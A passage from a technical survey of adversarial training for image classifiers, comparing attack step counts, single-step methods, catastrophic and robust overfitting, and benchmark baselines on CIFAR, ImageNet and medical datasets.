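| Attacked images only | 39.2% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Attacked and clean images | 20.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, with logit pairing | 23.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Attacked and clean images, separate normalisation | 38.3% | 34.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| The same, with logit pairing | 35.3% | 35.8% | 33.9% | 32.9% |

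Logit pairing adds a loss term that encourages the model to give similar raw outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. When models were trained on attacked images alone, using five attack steps instead of 30 lowered the result by 3.3 points and took about a fifth of the computation. Under the two recipes that mixed in clean images without separate normalisation, models trained with five steps had almost no robustness.

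Xie and Yuille traced the difference to batch normalisation. Clean and attacked images produce signals with different means and spreads, and a single set of normalisation layers has to handle both. Giving each kind of image its own normalisation layers restored most of the robustness, even at *K* = 5. The problem did not appear on ImageNet with a smaller limit of 8/255, and other researchers had found that mixing in clean images did no harm on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. The collapse is therefore a risk of particular recipes on hard tasks, and only weak evidence about the CIFAR-10 results above.

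They also investigated why logit pairing, which its inventors had presented as a strong defence, had failed in independent tests. Starting from the original recipe, they changed the optimiser, learning rate, number of GPUs and other settings one at a time, but accuracy against a 2,000-step attack never rose above 3.3%. Raising *K* from 10 to 30 increased it to 23.0%. Against a ten-step attack, the two models scored 47.3% and 48.8%, so anyone testing with ten steps would have concluded that the extra training computation made almost no difference.

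### Changing *K* during training

With a fixed *K*, training uses as much computation on the first epoch as on the last, and as much on easy images as on hard ones. Several methods try to reduce computation where it matters least.

One of them ends the attack on each image shortly after the model first gets it wrong. A tolerance setting allows a few further steps, and the developer raises it as training goes on. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested this on a ResNet-18 with three schedules for raising the tolerance:

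| Attack during training | Clean | Robust (10 PGD steps) | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten steps | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Stopped early, tolerance raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| Stopped early, raised at 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Stopped early, raised at 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Early stopping raised clean accuracy by three to four points. It lowered accuracy by less than one point under PGD but by about two to two and a half points under AutoAttack, so the method gives up some robustness for clean accuracy, much as a lower β does in TRADES.

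Other schedules weaken the attack only at the beginning. Wang, Ma and colleagues replaced PGD with single-step FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final model was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They concluded that strong attacks early in training are unnecessary and may even do harm. Their full method sets a target for the convergence measure *c*, lowers it steadily to zero over the course of training, and stops attacking each image once it meets the current target. (Using FGSM for the whole of training risks catastrophic overfitting, in which, as *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes, the model fits the single-step attack within a couple of epochs.)

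Gupta, Dube and Verma, in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, went further and dropped the early attacks, training on clean images until the training loss levelled off and then switching to ten-step PGD. When they tested a fully trained model on adversarial examples made from its own earlier versions, it classified those from the early epochs almost as accurately as clean images, so the early attacks seemed to contribute little to the final model. All the runs below lasted 155 epochs on two V100 GPUs, and robust accuracy is measured against a ten-step PGD attack.

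| Network and dataset | Attacks throughout | Attacks delayed |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 hours, 48.5% | 7.8 hours, 49.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 6.8 hours, 41.0% | 3.7 hours, 41.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 hours, 37.0% | 1.6 hours, 40.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 6.9 hours, 15.2% | 4.0 hours, 15.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.6 hours, 14.2% | 1.4 hours, 14.2% |

An epoch without attacks took the WideResNet about a seventh as long as an epoch with them, so the time saved implies that it trained on clean images for roughly 85 of its 155 epochs. Switching to adversarial training after epoch 100, where the learning rate drops, reduced both clean and robust accuracy because the weights could no longer change enough to adapt.

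The gains in robust accuracy are less certain than the savings in time. When Gupta and colleagues also ended training soon after the first drop in the learning rate, the advantage of delayed attacks on ResNet-18 shrank from 3.4 points to 0.5, and on ResNet-50 it became a loss of 0.7. On the WideResNet, however, the advantage grew to 4.4 points (53.6% against 49.2%), and training took 4.1 hours instead of 10.9. They tested their models with PGD and with attacks transferred from other networks, but not with AutoAttack, an obvious omission given what Pang and colleagues found with early stopping.

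*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained on clean images for the first 20 of 100 epochs, which saved about 17% of the training time. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, from 36.23% to 36.21%, and clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%. AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 points on MNIST. However, the baselines are weak. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 48.51% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, so the shortcut might still harm a better-tuned model.

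The two studies also differ on how long the attack-free phase can last. In *Ignition Phase*, robust accuracy held steady when the phase took up to 30% of the epochs, then fell from 40.1% to 39.1% at 40% and to 36.8% at 50%. Gupta and colleagues extended the phase past 50% without losing robust accuracy. The learning rate may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues kept it high until epoch 100, while *Ignition Phase* lowered it continuously from the start, so the weights could adapt less after a late switch to adversarial training.

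Zheng and colleagues kept the attacks but made each one shorter. A model changes little from one epoch to the next, so an adversarial example from the last epoch usually still works in the current one. Their method stores each image's perturbation, continues from it in the next epoch, and resets it every ten epochs. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch carried over ten epochs produced as much loss as a standard 12-step attack. Random cropping and flipping would misalign the stored perturbation with the image, so the method reverses those transformations before saving the perturbation. Without this correction, robust accuracy with one step per epoch fell from 50.96% to 42.55%.

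With the correction, one step per epoch reached 50.96% in 134 minutes, compared with 47.07% in 2,027 minutes for ordinary ten-step training. Reuse explains only part of this fifteenfold difference in time. With ten steps per epoch, the new method did as many attack steps per image as the baseline but took only 690 minutes. This remaining factor of three probably comes from a shorter schedule, since Zheng and colleagues trained their own models for 40 epochs and used the recommended settings for the baselines. Under TRADES, the ten-step baseline was stronger, reaching 56.60% compared with 54.50% for one step per epoch.

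### Does a stronger training attack give a more robust model?

The argument for a large *K* depends on three claims: that more steps make the attack stronger, that training against a stronger attack lowers the worst-case loss on the training images, and that this improvement carries over to new images.

More steps make the attack stronger, up to a point. When Wang, Ma and colleagues followed 20 images through a PGD attack, their convergence measure fell steadily towards zero while the loss rose and then levelled off. Very long attacks gain little more against a model trained in the standard way. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, going from 20 test steps to 100 lowered accuracy by half a point or less.

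It is less certain whether stronger attacks lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues relied on Danskin's theorem, which assumes that the attack finds the maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that an attack that stops well short of the maximum can misdirect the weight update, and that developers routinely cut attacks short with a small iteration limit. This is a reason to use more steps. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts a different objection, that an image can have several equally harmful changes and an update that corrects for only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. The proposed remedy combines gradients from several adversarial examples of the same image. Using extra steps to refine a single example would not help.

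The ImageNet results are the best evidence against training with a very small *K*. Training against a short attack can lower the loss by making the model hard for that attack to search, without making it robust. The logit-pairing model trained with ten steps withstood a ten-step attack but failed almost entirely against 2,000 steps. A longer training attack prevents some of these failures, which matters more than the point or two at stake on CIFAR-10.

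The weakest inference is from robustness on training images to robustness on new ones. Rice and colleagues documented robust overfitting, in which a model can keep improving against attacks on its training images while getting worse against attacks on test images. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar when they compared their two methods on the WideResNet. Attacking from the first epoch gave a lower training loss than delaying the attacks, but also a lower robust accuracy on the test set.

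## Single-step training and its speed claims

Training with one attack step takes less than a quarter of the computation of training with ten. For years this saving seemed useless because models trained with plain FGSM had no robustness to multi-step attacks. Two methods from 2019 and 2020 overcame this problem, and their papers reported very large speedups. Most of the 2020 method's speedup came from changes that would make any kind of adversarial training faster.

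### Free adversarial training

Every weight update already runs a backward pass through the network. Continuing that pass back to the pixels also gives the gradient an attacker needs, at almost no extra cost. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, built a training method on this. It keeps a perturbation δ and repeats three steps *m* times on each batch:

1. Add δ to the images and run one forward and one backward pass, which gives gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
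2. Change the weights using the weight gradients.
3. Move each value of δ by the full ε in the direction of its pixel gradient's sign, then clip it to the perturbation limit.

Each batch starts from the δ left over from the previous batch. Each batch produces *m* updates, so the developer divides the number of epochs by *m* to keep the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training. With *m* = 8, a schedule of 205 epochs becomes about 26 passes through the data. The attack is always slightly out of date, because each pixel gradient is computed with the weights before an update and the resulting perturbation is used to train the weights after it.

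Shafahi and colleagues tested several values of *m* with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | Robust (20 PGD steps) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, *m* = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, *m* = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, *m* = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD, *K* = 7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

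Free training replays each batch *m* times. With *m* = 8, it produced a model about as robust as seven-step PGD training did, in a seventh of the time. Clean accuracy fell as *m* rose. Replaying batches lowers clean accuracy somewhat even without attacks, but a model trained on clean images with *m* = 16 still exceeded 87.25% clean accuracy, so replay alone does not explain the drop.

The method is free only in comparison with an ordinary training run of the same length, which here took 13 hours. Researchers still use it, for example to train the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

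### Random starts and the 6-minute model

Wong, Rice and Kolter suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from a nonzero perturbation. In *Fast is better than free*, they gave FGSM a random start. Their method shifts each pixel value by a random amount within the limit ε (8/255), takes one step of 1.25ε (10/255), clips the result and updates the weights. Without the random start, FGSM moves almost every pixel by exactly 8 levels, so the model rarely trains on smaller changes.

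Robust accuracy depended on both the starting perturbation and the step size used in training. Under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, a model trained from a zero start had 0.00% accuracy. A random start raised this to 44.01% with steps of ε and 46.06% with steps of 1.25ε. With steps of 2ε, accuracy fell back to 0.00%, because a step that long always ends at the edge of the allowed perturbation range, wherever it starts.

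Wong and colleagues showed that FGSM training produced real robustness, at least on MNIST, an easy dataset, by testing small networks with an exact verification method instead of an attack. They proved that 96.8% of test images were safe at a perturbation limit of 0.1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) after FGSM training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

They also reported training a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, when Mądry's group had needed days. This comparison changed several things at once. The fast recipe borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for training networks quickly: a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run, and mixed-precision arithmetic, which does most calculations with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. It also used a smaller network. Wong and colleagues timed the older methods on their own GPU and applied the fast recipe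 to them too:

| Method | Recipe | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, *K* = 7 | Original | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, *m* = 8 | Original | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD, *K* = 7 | Fast | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, *m* = 8 | Fast | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, random start | Fast | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

The overall speedup from the first row to the last is 783, which splits into three factors:

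$$783 \;\approx\; 20.5 \times 13.9 \times 2.8$$

The first factor is the shorter schedule, which cut PGD training from 205 epochs to 10. The second is the shorter time per PGD epoch, which reflects the smaller network, mixed-precision arithmetic and different code. Wong and colleagues did not time mixed precision separately on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it reduced training time by 17% for FGSM and 26% for free training, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the factor of 13.9.

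Only the last factor, 2.8, comes from replacing seven-step PGD with FGSM. An FGSM epoch was 4.1 times as fast as a PGD epoch, close to the factor of 4 expected from running two forward-backward passes instead of eight. But FGSM needed 15 epochs to reach 45%, while PGD needed 10. Free training gained less from the short schedule, so it lost its advantage and took as long as PGD.

The ImageNet comparison also mixes the effect of the training method with that of numerical precision. Wong and colleagues compared 12 hours for FGSM training in mixed precision with 52 hours for free training in 32-bit arithmetic. Free training took 39 hours in mixed precision, so the speedup at equal precision was 3.2 times rather than 4.3 times.

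Wong and colleagues' claim that FGSM training is as effective as PGD training also depends on the baseline. FGSM's robust accuracy of 46.06% is slightly above the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD. But when Wong and colleagues trained with PGD for 40 epochs using the fast recipe, robust accuracy reached 50.69%, 4.6 points higher than with FGSM. The PGD run took 69 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for 30 epochs of FGSM.

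### Catastrophic overfitting

A single-step method can fail suddenly partway through training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Over 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

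During the same 100 batches, the FGSM attack stopped finding harmful changes. Pan found that the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. From then on, the model was in effect training on clean images.

The training loss barely changes when robustness collapses. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust running average to their collapsed values, rebuilding the attack at each point. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its original level, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss changes so little, further training is unlikely to undo the damage.

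One explanation is that the model learns to recognise a pattern in the perturbation instead of the object. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the perturbation can contain a pattern specific to that label. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) tests this by giving each image a random label and building the perturbation for that label. If the model then predicts the random label, the perturbation is determining the prediction. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the effect to a backdoor attack, in which a hidden trigger in the input controls the prediction.

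This would explain why collapsed models can do better on attacked images than on clean ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network with plain FGSM on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. It classified 36.54% of clean images correctly, 80.81% under FGSM and 0.42% under AutoAttack.

Detecting the collapse requires a multi-step attack, though a few steps can be enough. Wong and colleagues ran five PGD steps on a single training batch after each epoch and stopped training if accuracy dropped suddenly. This added very little computation and recovered 38.86% robust accuracy from the model with a zero start. An attack that is too weak can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three PGD steps rose to 86% while ten steps defeated the model.

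Teymourian and colleagues proposed an earlier warning sign that requires almost no extra computation. Single-step training already computes a pixel gradient for the attack, and the weight update can produce another at the attacked image, as in free training. If the two gradients point in very different directions, the loss surface between the two inputs is no longer close to flat. In one CIFAR-10 run, the gradients' similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

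### What the remedies cost

Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to compare fast methods under the same conditions. They reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase, including two multi-step baselines, and trained each for 100 epochs with batches of 128 images and no extra data. All the CIFAR models are ResNet-18s, and the models for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, use a close variant. They ran each method three times with different random seeds and kept the checkpoint with the best ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images.

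Using the same schedule and network removes two of the three factors in the speedup above, so the remaining differences in time come mostly from the methods themselves. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Method | Remedy for collapse | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT | None | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
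| Free-AT | Replayed batches | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | Larger random start | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | Penalty on changing gradients | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| ELLE | Penalty on a curved loss surface | 77.78% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 |
| LIET | Start that hides the label | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | Penalty on changing outputs | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 |

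GradAlign, from 2020, penalises the model when the pixel gradients at two nearby points have different directions, because a single step works well when the gradient stays the same along the way. Training on this penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. GradAlign took nearly three times as long as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,575 seconds for multi-step PGD training.

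N-FGSM, from 2022, draws the random start from a range wider than the perturbation limit and does not clip the result. This makes the perturbations more varied and adds no passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, it produced models almost as robust as GradAlign's in about a third of the training time.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LIET to address label leakage. The method chooses starting points that make the label harder to recover from the perturbation, and adds a loss term that keeps predictions for clean and attacked images similar. LIET took 37% longer than FGSM-RS.

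A remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on other datasets. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues measured AutoAttack accuracies of 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.77% for GradAlign, even after some tuning for the dataset. But on TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, N-FGSM reached 48.15%, close to ten-step PGD's 48.56%.

Their own method, SORA, adapts the step size to the shape of the loss surface:

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big), \qquad v = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

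Here *g* is the pixel gradient before the step and *g′* the gradient after it. If the gradient does not change, *v* equals 1 and the attack uses its largest step. As the loss surface curves, *v* falls and the step shrinks. With SORA's settings, the step is 16/255 when *v* is above about 0.68, roughly 10/255 when *v* is 0.5, and 5/255 when *v* is 0. SORA needs no extra passes because it uses a running average of *v* from earlier batches. Each pixel value then changes by a random fraction of the step.

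On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step size for nearly all of training, but on PathMNIST it adjusted the step size continually. It reached 35.54% there, far above N-FGSM but below two-step PGD training (40.84%) and ten-step PGD training (50.70%). A second attack step helped more on this dataset than any of the single-step remedies. Teymourian and colleagues accept that multi-step training may be the better choice when computation is not a major concern.

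Pan's remedy repairs collapses after they happen. The running average of the weights changes slowly and often stays robust when the current weights collapse. Training therefore resets the weights to their average whenever ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs, this accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while in collapsing runs it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch.

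The threshold has to be low enough to detect the collapse in its first epoch. With a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch too late, to an average the collapse had already damaged, and finished at 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same run finished at 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points.

Across four seeds, Pan's method averaged 50.45% in the FastAT setting. Without the resets, two of the four runs collapsed to about 7.5%. Each run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 hours for the strongest of the simpler fast methods and about 2 hours for PGD training. The extra time over the simpler methods comes from the loss, which needs a third forward pass for each batch. The resets add no passes, because the benchmark already measures held-out accuracy after every epoch. However, they depend on the loss to keep the average robust. With plain FGSM, the average collapses too, and the method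 reached only 38.34%.

### Two baselines for multi-step training

FastAT has two rows for multi-step PGD training, PGD-AT and PGD-AT-WA. The second uses weight averaging. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy, clean accuracy and training time:

| Dataset | LIET | PGD-AT | PGD-AT-WA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.99%, 80.68%, 2,605 s | 44.33%, 85.35%, 6,954 s | 50.49%, 82.36%, 7,027 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.64%, 50.47%, 2,344 s | 21.44%, 59.11%, 6,724 s | 26.90%, 57.62%, 7,015 s |
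| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.88%, 44.80%, 11,463 s | 17.04%, 51.37%, 28,575 s | 19.77%, 48.07%, 28,573 s |

On CIFAR-10, LIET is 5.7 points more robust than PGD-AT but half a point less robust than PGD-AT-WA. Of the 18 single-step methods in the benchmark, 14 beat PGD-AT, but none beats PGD-AT-WA. Adding weight averaging to PGD training raised robustness by 6.2 points and took only 73 more seconds, so a comparison with PGD-AT reflects averaging more than the number of attack steps.

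The fair baseline depends on whether the single-step methods also used weight averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing (which makes the training labels less certain) uniformly to every method. But the benchmark lists PGD-AT-WA separately from PGD-AT, so this cannot be literally true of PGD-AT.

The memory figures suggest that PGD-AT was the only method trained without weight averaging. Every other method needed at least 0.09 GB more on CIFAR-10. PGD-AT-WA needed about that much more than PGD-AT on all three datasets, even though training on Tiny-ImageNet takes over three times as much memory in total. A stored copy of the weights would produce this pattern, since its size hardly depends on the images. Pan's later paper also describes the plain FGSM row as "EMA-rescued", meaning that weight averaging saved it. Whether PGD-AT also lacked label smoothing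 cannot be determined from memory use, because label smoothing needs no extra storage.

PGD-AT-WA is therefore the right comparison for LIET and the other single-step methods. PGD-AT also looks weak for a model without averaging, since Pang and colleagues' ten-step ResNet-18 scored about four points higher under AutoAttack. Robust overfitting may explain part of the difference, although choosing the best checkpoint should have limited its effect.

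LIET still compares well with PGD-AT-WA. On CIFAR-10 it takes 37% as long to train and loses half a point of robust accuracy, which is a small difference but over three times the standard deviation between seeds. On Tiny-ImageNet its robust accuracy is 0.11 points higher, which is within that variation. LIET leads on CIFAR-10 under plain PGD attacks, but not under AutoAttack. It loses more clean accuracy than robust accuracy, trailing by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.2 on CIFAR-100.

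Pan is first author on both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent replication would be useful. Pan and Yao have published their code and settings, which makes one possible.

### Variation between seeds

The main risk of single-step training is that an occasional run loses nearly all its robustness, and averages hide this. ELLE's result of 32.46 ± 25.27% is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. FGSM-RS also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points, compared with 0.15 for PGD-AT-WA.

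A single-step method that is stable on one dataset can be unstable on another. NuAT had the highest average of the single-step methods on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. On CIFAR-100, its average fell to 14.41 ± 3.29%, about 12 points below LIET. Pan traced this to the strength of NuAT's penalty, which needs a much lower setting on the harder datasets.

Three seeds are too few to rule out a collapse. A method that fails in one run in five has a 51% chance of completing three runs without failing. Pan makes the same point about the reset method, whose four successful runs are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

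Failed runs and tuning also reduce the time saved. Teymourian and colleagues argue that many fast methods need careful tuning for each dataset, and that a developer who has to do this tuning might as well use PGD. On CIFAR-10, three LIET runs take 7,815 seconds, more than the 7,027 seconds for one run of PGD with weight averaging. LIET therefore saves time only if the developer finds working settings within two runs or can reuse settings someone else has found.

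## Training length: epochs, batches and updates

An adversarially trained model can lose much of its robustness if training continues too long, whereas ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving, or at least do not get worse. The best training length depends on the number of different images the model sees, the batch size and the learning rate schedule.

### Three measures of length

Training length can be measured in epochs, updates or distinct images. The number of distinct images indicates how much of the training is repetition. A run of *E* epochs with *n* images per epoch and a batch size of *B* makes *En*/*B* updates. The three measures rise and fall together only if the dataset and batch size stay the same.

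Epoch and update counts diverged widely when researchers began to train on synthetic images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added up to 50 million images generated by a diffusion model to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The table compares two of their runs with runs on CIFAR-10 alone by Rice and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues.

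| Run | Epochs | Batch size | Updates | Images processed | Distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | 200 | 128 | 78,200 | 10 million | 50,000 |
| Pang and colleagues, small batches | 110 | 128 | 43,010 | 5.5 million | 50,000 |
| Pang and colleagues, large batches | 110 | 512 | 10,780 | 5.5 million | 50,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, short | 400 | 2,048 | 9,800 | 20 million | about 16 million |
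| Wang and colleagues, long | 2,400 | 2,048 | 58,600 | 120 million | about 20 million |

The longest run has 12 times as many epochs as Rice and colleagues' run, but its batches are 16 times as large, so it has a quarter fewer updates. It processes 12 times as many images and would therefore take 12 times as much computation on the same network, with the same loss and number of attack steps.

An epoch can also process more images than the original training set contains. In one experiment, Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, used an ordinary classifier to guess their labels, and filled half of each batch with them. Each pass through CIFAR-10 then took 782 updates instead of 391, so an epoch needed twice as much computation.

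### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group with a WideResNet. They trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on test images reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first drop. Over the rest of training, which used about half of the total computation, it rose 8.2 points to 51.4%, while robust error on the training images kept falling.

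The same thing happened on three other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The perturbation limit was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 elsewhere.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy at best robust checkpoint | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
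| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because Rice and colleagues continued training an existing model, clean accuracy collapsed too, and robust accuracy varied by about nine points over the last five epochs.

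Unlike catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger attack can reveal on the training images themselves, robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images.

A larger network does not prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their WideResNet, the best robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, but the final figure was still seven points below the best.

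### Early stopping and the TRADES comparison

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the most robust epoch. Rice and colleagues found that this made plain PGD training as robust as TRADES, which researchers had regarded as a clear improvement on PGD training. With the same network and 20-step attack, early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES.

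The TRADES figure depended on early stopping. The published code divided the learning rate at epoch 75 and ended training one epoch later. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for 200 epochs, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. Earlier comparisons had therefore used a TRADES model near its peak and PGD-trained models well past theirs, so much of the apparent gain came from the stopping point. Rice and colleagues tested only with PGD, so their result doesn't show whether TRADES has an advantage under AutoAttack.

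Other remedies did not beat early stopping on a ResNet-18, which gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Training to the end gave 51.2% with cutout, which masks part of each image, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images.

Early stopping can also save computation if the developer ends the run early instead of finishing it and going back to an old checkpoint. Ending at epoch 105 instead of 200 would save 47%. Checking 1,000 held-out images with a ten-step attack after each epoch takes about 21,000 forward passes, under 2% of the 1.15 million that an epoch of ten-step PGD training takes.

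### The role of the learning rate

In the CIFAR-10 runs, robust accuracy jumped when the learning rate dropped suddenly, but it began to fall soon afterwards. To see whether a gentler schedule could keep the jump and avoid the fall, Rice and colleagues tried four alternatives on a ResNet-18: a staircase of small reductions over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine curve, and a cyclic schedule that rises and then falls. Robust overfitting appeared with all four, and the best checkpoint from each was worse than the best one from the schedule with the sudden drop.

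Suddenly dropping the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 raised the best robust accuracy modestly, from 53.3% to 54.0%. Starting at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1 reduced it to 49.0%.

A short schedule can finish before overfitting sets in. Rice and colleagues trained a model with single-step FGSM for 50 epochs on a cyclic schedule, and its final robust accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 46.3% for the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch FGSM run. The short run used a quarter of the computation and did not require choosing a checkpoint, but its length had to be chosen carefully, because too few epochs left the model undertrained and too many made it overfit.

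Robust overfitting does not require a drop in the learning rate, however. On SVHN, where training started at a lower rate, robustness began to fall before any drop. Wang and colleagues' runs without synthetic images are more informative because they stretched one smooth schedule over different lengths. Robustness peaked at epoch 86 of a 400-epoch run and epoch 88 of an 800-epoch run, even though these epochs were 22% and 11% of the way through their schedules.

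Those two runs used batches of 2,048. A third run, with batches of 512, peaked at epoch 91, after about 8,900 updates, compared with 2,100 for the 400-epoch run with larger batches. In these experiments, the start of overfitting followed the number of passes through the data much more closely than the number of updates.

### Choosing a checkpoint on test data

Many papers report the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the test set. This overstates robustness, because the highest of 200 measurements is likely to be partly luck. With 10,000 test images and robust accuracy near 53%, each measurement has a standard error of half a percentage point.

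Rice and colleagues measured the bias from choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy. They held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose the checkpoint instead. The chosen model had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, while the best checkpoint had 53.3%. This 0.2-point bias is small compared with the eight points that early stopping can save, but it is as large as some of the differences between published methods.

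The choice of checkpoint matters more when robust accuracy swings from one epoch to the next. In the run with extra unlabelled photographs, it averaged 52.9% over the final epochs but reached 59.8% at one checkpoint. Sampling error is only half a percentage point, so swings that large are mostly real differences between checkpoints, and Rice and colleagues could probably have found a checkpoint nearly as good using a validation set. But they chose this one on test data, so 59.8% is somewhat too high.

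The validation score also has to measure the kind of robustness the developer wants. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests Muon, a newer rule for turning gradients into weight updates, on models meant to resist several types of perturbation at once. By epochs 10 to 15, Muon reached 40–44% accuracy against the combined attacks, compared with 25–35% for stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimiser. Several runs still lost much of their robustness by the end of training. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints by validation accuracy against all the attacks together, because choosing by clean accuracy or by accuracy against one type of attack can select the wrong epoch.

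### Longer training with generated images

Wang and colleagues fixed the size of an epoch at 50,000 images, regardless of how many generated images they had. With 20 million generated images, each epoch used 40,000 of them and 10,000 original images. An epoch was therefore a fixed amount of computation rather than a full pass through the training set. A full pass took 500 epochs for the generated images and five for the original ones.

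They trained WideResNet-28-10 models with TRADES and weight averaging, and used validation images to choose the early-stopped checkpoint:

| Generated images | Epochs | Most robust epoch | AutoAttack, early stopping | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57% | 44.89% |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13% | 44.58% |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66% | 65.63% |
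| 20 million | 1,200 | 1,154 | 66.31% | 66.60% |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14% | 67.10% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31% | 67.30% |

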